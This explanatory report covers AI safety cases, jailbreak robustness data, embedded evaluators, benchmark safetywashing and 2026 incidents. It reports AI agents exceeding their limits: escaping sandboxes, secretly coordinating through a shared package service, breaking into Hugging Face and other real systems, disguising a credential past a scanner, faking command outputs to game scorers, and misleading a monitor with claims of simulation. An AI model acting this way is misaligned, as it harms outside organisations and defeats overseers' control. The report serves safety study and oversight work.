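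Safeguards reduce uplift by making an attempt take longer. Suppose a novice can use five answers a day, so using 100 answers from an unprotected assistant takes 20 days. If red-teaming suggests that getting those answers past the safeguards would take another 60 days, the novice would need 80 days to reach the same chance of success. Many people who would work for 20 days will give up before they reach 80.

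If novices made 20 attempts a year, and their average chance of success was 0.1% without the assistant and 0.3% with the safeguarded assistant, the assistant would add 0.04 successes a year, or one every 25 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a success would do.

The developer follows three policies. It doesn't release the assistant if the estimated risk is above the limit, it keeps red-teaming after release, and it corrects any problem within a month, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. In their example, risk took three months to pass the limit, because each novice still needed a long time to make use of the answers. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and the simulation used illustrative numbers. This kind of plan probably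 wouldn't work for a harm that someone could cause within days, and the paper doesn't resolve that problem.

The example also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. The argument in 2025 was that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That is harder to assume now. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at noticing tests, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. Neither finding shows that a model hid its willingness to help an attacker, but a developer would need new evidence for this part of the argument.

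Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they list expert judgement as the evidence for several of the claims. The estimate of 25 years in the example above could easily be 5 or 100. The format is still useful because a reader who disagrees can point to the claim that seems wrong, which is hard to do with a red-teaming result alone.

### The objection from safety engineering

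Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now write them for military aircraft, cars and offshore oil installations. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method.

In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until they retire the system. They list the hazards, remove those they can and reduce the rest. Someone then has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. In Britain the usual standard is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the person responsible can stop reducing it only when the expense and effort of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

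In most AI safety cases, the developer starts with a finished model and argues, in effect, that it is safe to release because tests haven't found anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues point out that this wouldn't satisfy anyone in aerospace. Engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its development. They also test it, for instance against bird strikes, but passing tests isn't enough to show that a plane is safe.

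For a language model, an earlier step might be to remove material about weapons from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this shows promise against complex harms such as help with building weapons, although developers can't easily be sure they have removed everything. In a full safety case, the developer would record whether they tried this and how much risk remained, then justify each later safeguard as a response to that risk.

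Feakins and colleagues at York also warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases make developers reason worse, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk from the start of development.

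They mainly criticize two papers from 2024, one of them also led by Joshua Clymer, and their criticism only partly applies to the later misuse example. That example includes constant testing after release and a deadline for acting on the results, which brings it closer to established practice. But it does start with a model that can already help people cause great harm, and it doesn't address whether the developer should have trained the model differently.

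Older industries also have some advantages that AI developers lack. Their hazards, such as metal fatigue, don't adapt to repairs the way attackers adapt to safeguards. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods will transfer badly to AI, and that the field doesn't yet have industry standards like those car makers can use to derive their safety requirements. They illustrate their approach with an outline built from published research. Nobody knows yet whether a company could keep a full-length case up to date for a model it changes every few months.

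### How strong are current safeguards?

The AI Security Institute has published some of the most useful measurements, because its testers attack leading companies' systems with their cooperation. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the Institute reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

Some safeguards had become much harder to break. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second. That is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, and an expert could still break the second in about a working day. A safety case like Clymer's would depend on how long a novice would need, which the Institute expects to be far longer but has not measured.

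Other systems and subjects had improved much less. Some very recent releases failed against basic attacks that anyone could look up, while others withstood attacks by specialists for many hours. The same model could be well defended on biology and poorly defended on other subjects. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were especially hard to protect because their developers can't fix copies that other people are running.

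More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they withstood attacks. The Institute concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. This suggests that weak safeguards often reflect a company's priorities, since other companies have shown that stronger ones are possible.

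In their November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues found slow progress in defending against attacks that use specially written inputs to get round a model's safeguards. Success rates reported by the developers themselves had fallen slightly, but sophisticated attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, so a success rate for single attempts can be misleading.

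Bengio and colleagues favour layered safeguards, but say the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice has important gaps. Companies develop and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect data systematically. Researchers also have few measurements of how much protection each layer adds in real use.

The unevenness persisted into 2026. In August, FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which covers weapons and offensive cybersecurity. Some systems resisted every kind of attack FAR.AI tried, while others had many weaknesses. Several frontier models didn't meet FAR.AI's proposed minimal standard, which requires only reasonable protection against a set of readily available attacks.

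### Who should do the testing?

Developers know their own systems best. They have the logs and the classifiers' scores, and they can test each version as they build it. But a bad result may delay a product they want to sell, so they have more reason than outsiders to pass a weak safeguard. Outsiders often get limited access and little time. The AI Security Institute recommends using both, with third parties either gathering evidence themselves or checking the developer's.

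Developers have had a lot of control over outside checks. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). When an assessor does see confidential material, the developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. The paper proposes giving outside auditors secure access to non-public information so they can verify companies' safety claims. Such access helped the AI Security Institute test Anthropic's classifiers, and the Institute says it also helped in its work with OpenAI.

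A company can also separate its own testers from its product managers, as banks do with their auditors. Stelling and colleagues found little sign of this in the twelve safety policies. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Some companies may have these roles without mentioning them in their policies, but outsiders can't rely on arrangements they don't know about.

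### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would bring in embedded evaluators, people from other organisations who would have roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same pledge on 12 September. At the end of the month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

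The case for embedding evaluators is that they can see what outsiders miss when shown only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Apollo argues that checks on a final version couldn't have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such checks also reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model by staff. Apollo tests models for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a stake in the idea. Still, the incident does support its argument.

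Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This would work well with safety cases, since a written list of claims gives evaluators something definite to check. Apollo also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

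Anthropic moved first, with the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has many other clients and can probably risk displeasing Anthropic, but critical findings could still harm their joint business.

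On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and holding early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. METR seems to fit the open letter's standard better than Accenture does.

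In comments for Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that METR's team of six was large enough. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He still welcomed the step but considered it a pilot. Six people could usefully investigate a few important claims in depth, but they couldn't vouch for the whole company.

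OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised the choice of partners and the planned investigations, but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge because it didn't provide employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He hoped this first phase would lead to the access Altman had promised. Relations with evaluators were already a source of conflict at OpenAI. Two employees dismissed in October said they believed the reason was their communication with outside evaluators, which the company disputes.

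None of these commitments settles who should pay for evaluations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money". Formosa Deportiva also ran the report, as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. An evaluator with its own funding can publish an unwelcome finding without losing a client, but it still needs the company to grant it access.

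## What happens when safeguards are needed during research itself?

Models can now cause harm before release, during training, evaluation and internal deployment, in which a company's own staff use a model before or without releasing it. Models in development run commands, install software and work on a task for hours, and a developer may have thousands of them working at once. A safety case that starts with a finished model assumes that the model did little harm before release, which was reasonable when an unreleased model could only write text for the researchers who built it.

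Developers try to contain these models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what a model's actions can affect. Evaluations of hacking ability depend heavily on sandboxes because testers switch off the safeguards that would block a model's attacks, to find out how dangerous it could be. The most capable unreleased models therefore attempt hacking with fewer protections than their public versions will have. In 2026 this arrangement failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

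### OpenAI's pause in internal use

A milder failure occurred during internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company.

In one test, the model had to improve the training of a small language model for a public contest. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest rules, entrants were to post theirs on a public website. The model followed the contest rules. The sandbox was supposed to prevent this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. On another task, a security scanner blocked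 a login credential, so the model disguised it to get it past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model. The existing controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss a harmful plan whose steps each looked acceptable. Staff built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. They also turned the earlier failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. When they replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad behaviour. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention.

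OpenAI had mainly lacked a research insight. Its tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, and hadn't revealed that a more persistent model would treat a blocked action as a problem to solve. Once staff had seen this happen, the engineering followed quickly. The evidence that the new safeguards work is thin, though, because the replayed cases were ones OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low in severity. That seems generous for one of the misses, a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out.

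### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff linked a break-in at Hugging Face to the company's own agents. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they shared a service for installing software packages. They used it to leave each other messages, and they found previously unknown flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

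METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

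Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, and some refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission.

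OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. The technical report from OpenAI gives the sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
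- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had brought down the package service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, but the leaders of the response didn't grasp that the board existed or why it mattered.
- On 7 July, the evaluations resumed. Agents had a new board the next day.
- On 19 July, another alert finally led staff to stop the evaluation. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

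The response on 27 June shows most clearly that a procedure was missing. People had noticed the right thing, but they had no rule for when to stop a run or who needed to know.

OpenAI also didn't run monitors on these evaluations, although it already used them to read the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents. It claims its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but staff had improved the monitor using what they learned from this incident, so the incident isn't a fair test of it.

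A classifier that blocks hacking would also have blocked a test of hacking, so switching on all the product's safeguards wouldn't have worked. But a smaller change might have helped a great deal. In preliminary experiments, giving models the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT reduced their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

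Unsolved tasks and flawed training rewards may help explain why so many agents behaved this way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round a broken task by tampering with the systems around it. Such tampering became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. OpenAI is now building training tasks that reward an agent for stopping when a task is impossible, and others that teach it to distrust unauthorised instructions. It is not yet known whether such training will keep working in very persistent models.

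This explanation depends on OpenAI's own review. The outside investigators' agreement excluded the causes in training, the safeguards and the planned repairs from their investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they wrote that it removed nothing important without a note. The investigators found false command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, where agents had been testing ways to fool the scorer, whereas OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both could be true if the logs accurately recorded outputs that were already false, but those logs could still mislead a monitor.

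### Anthropic's evaluation breaches

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing its own records and stopped all cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

An outside partner had built the exercises, and the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. But a configuration error had left the connection open, so these models didn't have to escape from anything. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model also attacked outside systems, but stopped when it concluded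 they were real. When researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued attacking.

Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts where the model had internet access, including a fourth incident from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Before the fourth incident was public, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already complained in a letter that the earliest known incident went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

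The missing engineering here was basic. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had no procedure for verifying that a sandbox was sealed before a run, and for most evaluations staff checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

A safeguard can also be missing from research that involves no hacking. Anthropic didn't run its bioweapon classifiers on contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026, eleven months after it first deployed the classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had a working filter but left a large part of its own research uncovered, though this doesn't show that any contractor misused a model.

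### Pauses, staff moves and new rules

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It later began a two-week pause in some training of models intended for release. Anthropic then became the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, responders have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false and should pause the activity if they can't. If this rule had existed on 27 June, and the alert had counted as severe, staff would have been expected to pause the run unless they could show that the alarm was false.

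Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused its riskier training environments, which are simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning. During the pause, its staff built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a sandbox, blocks the action before it runs, and alerts a person. They modified it for training so that models wouldn't learn to evade it. By 31 August most training had resumed, though some environments had yet to be reviewed.

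Anthropic also asked outside testers to start checking that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, having the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirming that each task has a solution. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access, since that claim may be wrong.

Anthropic moved the most staff before anyone had discovered these incidents. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, prompted by more capable models and heavier use of agents inside the company. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers moved to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work. Because Anthropic described the effort publicly only at the end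 of August, it can look like a response to the July disclosures. The effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, because nobody had recognised the risk there, so the extra staff didn't help with them.

That same month, Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on changes to its training environments because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Some faulty environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms.

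On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. This is close to requiring a safety case before training, which would partly answer the complaint from Feakins and colleagues that AI developers start their safety cases too late. Such a case would be hard to write because the model doesn't exist yet, and evidence from smaller or earlier models may mislead. It would have done so for the long-running model, because its predecessors gave up when a sandbox blocked them. Behaviour can also get worse during a run, so the developer would have to keep checking that the safety case still holds and agree in advance on what would make it stop the run. OpenAI is introducing thresholds for intervening during training, though it describes them only in general terms.

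### Would better security have been enough?

The incidents can look like failures of ordinary security. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its cases. At OpenAI, many research jobs shared a login for the package service, and existing monitors weren't running on the evaluations. Engineers could have fixed these weaknesses without learning anything new about how models think.

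OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. More layers of isolation would make escape harder, though engineers would have to keep improving them as models improve. Isolation also isn't an option for agents that need the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions.

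Others may see an unsolved alignment problem that security only contains. Anthropic has moved towards this view. In July it called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 could see and reran it from points in the original record. Clearer evidence that the systems were real didn't change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

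That bias also weakened one of the safeguards. A monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it accepted the model's written claim that it was in a simulation. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them. The newer classifier that blocks escape attempts caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built it with knowledge of the incidents.

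Some evidence suggests that security and alignment are not a simple either-or choice. Anthropic deliberately trained a Claude Opus model to cheat for rewards, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested ever did. A simulation can't show what caused the real attack, but the result suggests that faulty training tasks can make a model more likely to do harm. Finding and fixing such tasks is laborious engineering, and it may also be some of the more useful alignment work available.

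Anthropic hasn't solved the problem. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower figure may overstate the danger, because the newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. But Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for the biased reasoning, and it hadn't been tracking the problem closely while it declined. Because nobody can fully explain the improvement, it could easily disappear in the next model.

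The case for doing the security work first is strong, because sealed environments and working alarms would have prevented much of the harm and don't require a theory of why models misbehave. They also give researchers time to look for one. Outsiders will need more access to judge whether the companies have found the causes. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and it could do neither during its six days at OpenAI. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

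## How do incentives in AI companies shape safety research?

Anthropic ran its bioweapon classifiers on customers' conversations long before it ran them on its contractors' conversations. That order may reflect where most of the risk was. Commercial incentives could also explain it, because outsiders notice failures in a product but rarely hear about failures in the research behind it.

Companies' priorities also affect the rest of the field. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had more citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the six American universities that Strauss and colleagues studied.

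### Safety work that also improves the product

Some safety research makes a model more useful as well as safer, which gives companies a reason to prefer it. The risk is that a company presents a more capable model as a safer one. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the scope for this by checking whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

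They first needed a single number for capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted mix of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its total on that mix,

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

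where each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, unrelated rankings about 0%, and reversed rankings −100%. The team treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

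| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
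| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. GPQA's designers, for example, wanted difficult questions for experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors, but a company can raise its GPQA score just by training a larger model. The negative correlation for WMDP is expected because the benchmark tests knowledge with the scoring reversed. The negative correlation for sycophancy is more informative because it means that more capable models tended to flatter users more.

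Calibration shows how a reasonable-looking measure can mix safety with capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. In a simple form, where c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score splits into two averages:

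Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration, while the second shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. Model B is right 95% of the time but assigns 99% confidence to every answer. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is about 0.049, which looks much better. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone.

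### How much do the correlations prove?

The correlations show that a company could pass off capability as safety, not that companies do. Ren and colleagues do give an example, in which Google DeepMind reported scores on one part of a bias test as a safety result, although that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability and the test's designers had included it only for comparison. They also blame people outside companies, such as researchers who describe ordinary capability work as safety to win grants.

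The wide range of model sizes probably made some correlations larger. The smallest model had half a billion parameters and others had more than a hundred times as many. Across such a range, scores on nearly any test that requires understanding the question will track capability. The correlations are also less relevant when a developer tries a new training method on a single model. If the model's TruthfulQA score rises, the method may well have helped. Ren and colleagues accept this, but doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

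A benchmark can track capability and still measure something that matters for safety. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, that is good news, but it suggests that safety researchers should work on something else. Ren and colleagues agree, and want anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. They also want companies to claim progress on safety only when it goes beyond what greater capability alone would have brought.

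Later evidence supports parts of this. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found, using different data, that more capable models weren't reliably safer, which agrees with the weak correlations for jailbreaks. MASK, a 2025 benchmark, separates honesty from accuracy by eliciting a model's beliefs and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This is a less independent check, because some of the same people, including Richard Ren, built MASK.

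If companies only funded safety work that improved the product, they would neglect safety problems that don't improve with capability. Bias roughly fits that prediction. The main bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability, and Strauss and colleagues found that companies' attention to bias had waned, which left the subject mostly to universities. Jailbreaks don't fit the prediction. Resistance to them didn't improve with capability, and few customers ask for it, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put a lot of work into it, so they must have some motive other than making the product more useful.

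### Launch rules and the price of delay

One explanation is that Anthropic's own policy barred it from launching without better safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original version as committing the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

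Anthropic (2026) credits this rule with pushing it to develop its input and output classifiers, and says it met the requirement "at reasonable costs". The claim is credible, though a company's praise for its own policy deserves some suspicion. The policy made jailbreak resistance a condition for selling the next model, so the product teams needed the safeguard as much as the safety teams did.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained the commitment to pause. The announcement gives three reasons:

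- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
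- The company might not be able to meet the highest requirements alone. As an example, it cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which considers protection of a model's weights against the most capable states "currently not possible".

According to Firstpost, the company cited the lack of effective regulation and "heightened competition", which isn't on that list, in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

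The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals, and the company promises to grade its own progress towards them. Anthropic also promises to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Critics also worried that other companies could reasonably ask why they should promise what Anthropic wouldn't.

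Anthropic reasonably argues that if it stopped alone, less careful competitors could overtake it, and the world might be no safer. It had also always said that it would revise the policy. But the timing of the change strengthens the critics' case. Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the levels where keeping the commitment might have required a very large sacrifice. The rule had worked when compliance demanded less, but it was never tested under those harder conditions.

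Without the commitment, Anthropic still paused some training and moved engineers from product work to security in 2026, so the change didn't rule out all delays. But those pauses lasted weeks, and some followed break-ins that the company had to explain in public. It's hard to infer from them whether the company would stop for six months over a danger that only its own researchers could see.

Other companies have kept similar flexibility. Stelling and colleagues found that several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry even if no company wants to be the worst. Some had weakened their commitments without recording what changed and why. Anthropic does better here, since it published marked-up versions of the three further revisions it made by the end of May 2026.

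California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework. This makes the developer's promises somewhat more binding, but it may also give developers a reason to promise less. The fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

### Less time to test

Competition also affects how long companies test their models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, down from months in the past. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be true, and shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, though automated tests mostly find the problems they were designed to find.

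OpenAI had this problem the same month, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it agreed with nearly everything they said. Before release, some expert testers had felt that something was wrong, but trials with users were positive and OpenAI went ahead. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) points out that OpenAI admitted in its review that it had no evaluation for sycophancy before deployment. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the release process.

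The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered OpenAI's flattering model an honest technical mistake by a company that cares more about useful answers than about keeping people hooked. The AI Disclosures Project replied that even if the mistake was honest, OpenAI's hurry still needed explaining, and that the company was competing for market share. Both views could be true even if nobody at OpenAI wanted a flattering model. Trials that compare versions by user preference tend to favour flattery because people enjoy it, and a team under time pressure is more likely to accept the measure it already has.

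### Control over publication

A company can also influence research after it is finished by deciding who gets to read it. In 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* that the company had tightened its review of papers to protect its edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

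ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers at Google DeepMind sometimes held papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely. The restrictions applied to sensitive details of the Gemini models and to comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Managers also withheld some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems because they didn't want to seem hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as the competitor involved.

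DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research. *Shifting Tides* (Berkowitz), a blog post about the report, gives a fuller version of DeepMind's reply, which mentions hundreds of papers a year, an aim of telling researchers early what they could publish, and a policy of responsible disclosure, which means giving the owner of a flawed system time to fix it before the flaw is published. Responsible disclosure is a good reason to delay a paper on a vulnerability, but not to withhold it permanently.

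Most of these complaints were about commercial secrets, and all of them came from one newspaper's anonymous sources. DeepMind has also published unflattering safety results since then. In its January 2026 paper on Gemini's probes, it disclosed attacks that the probes missed, which suggests it has no blanket ban on publishing bad news.

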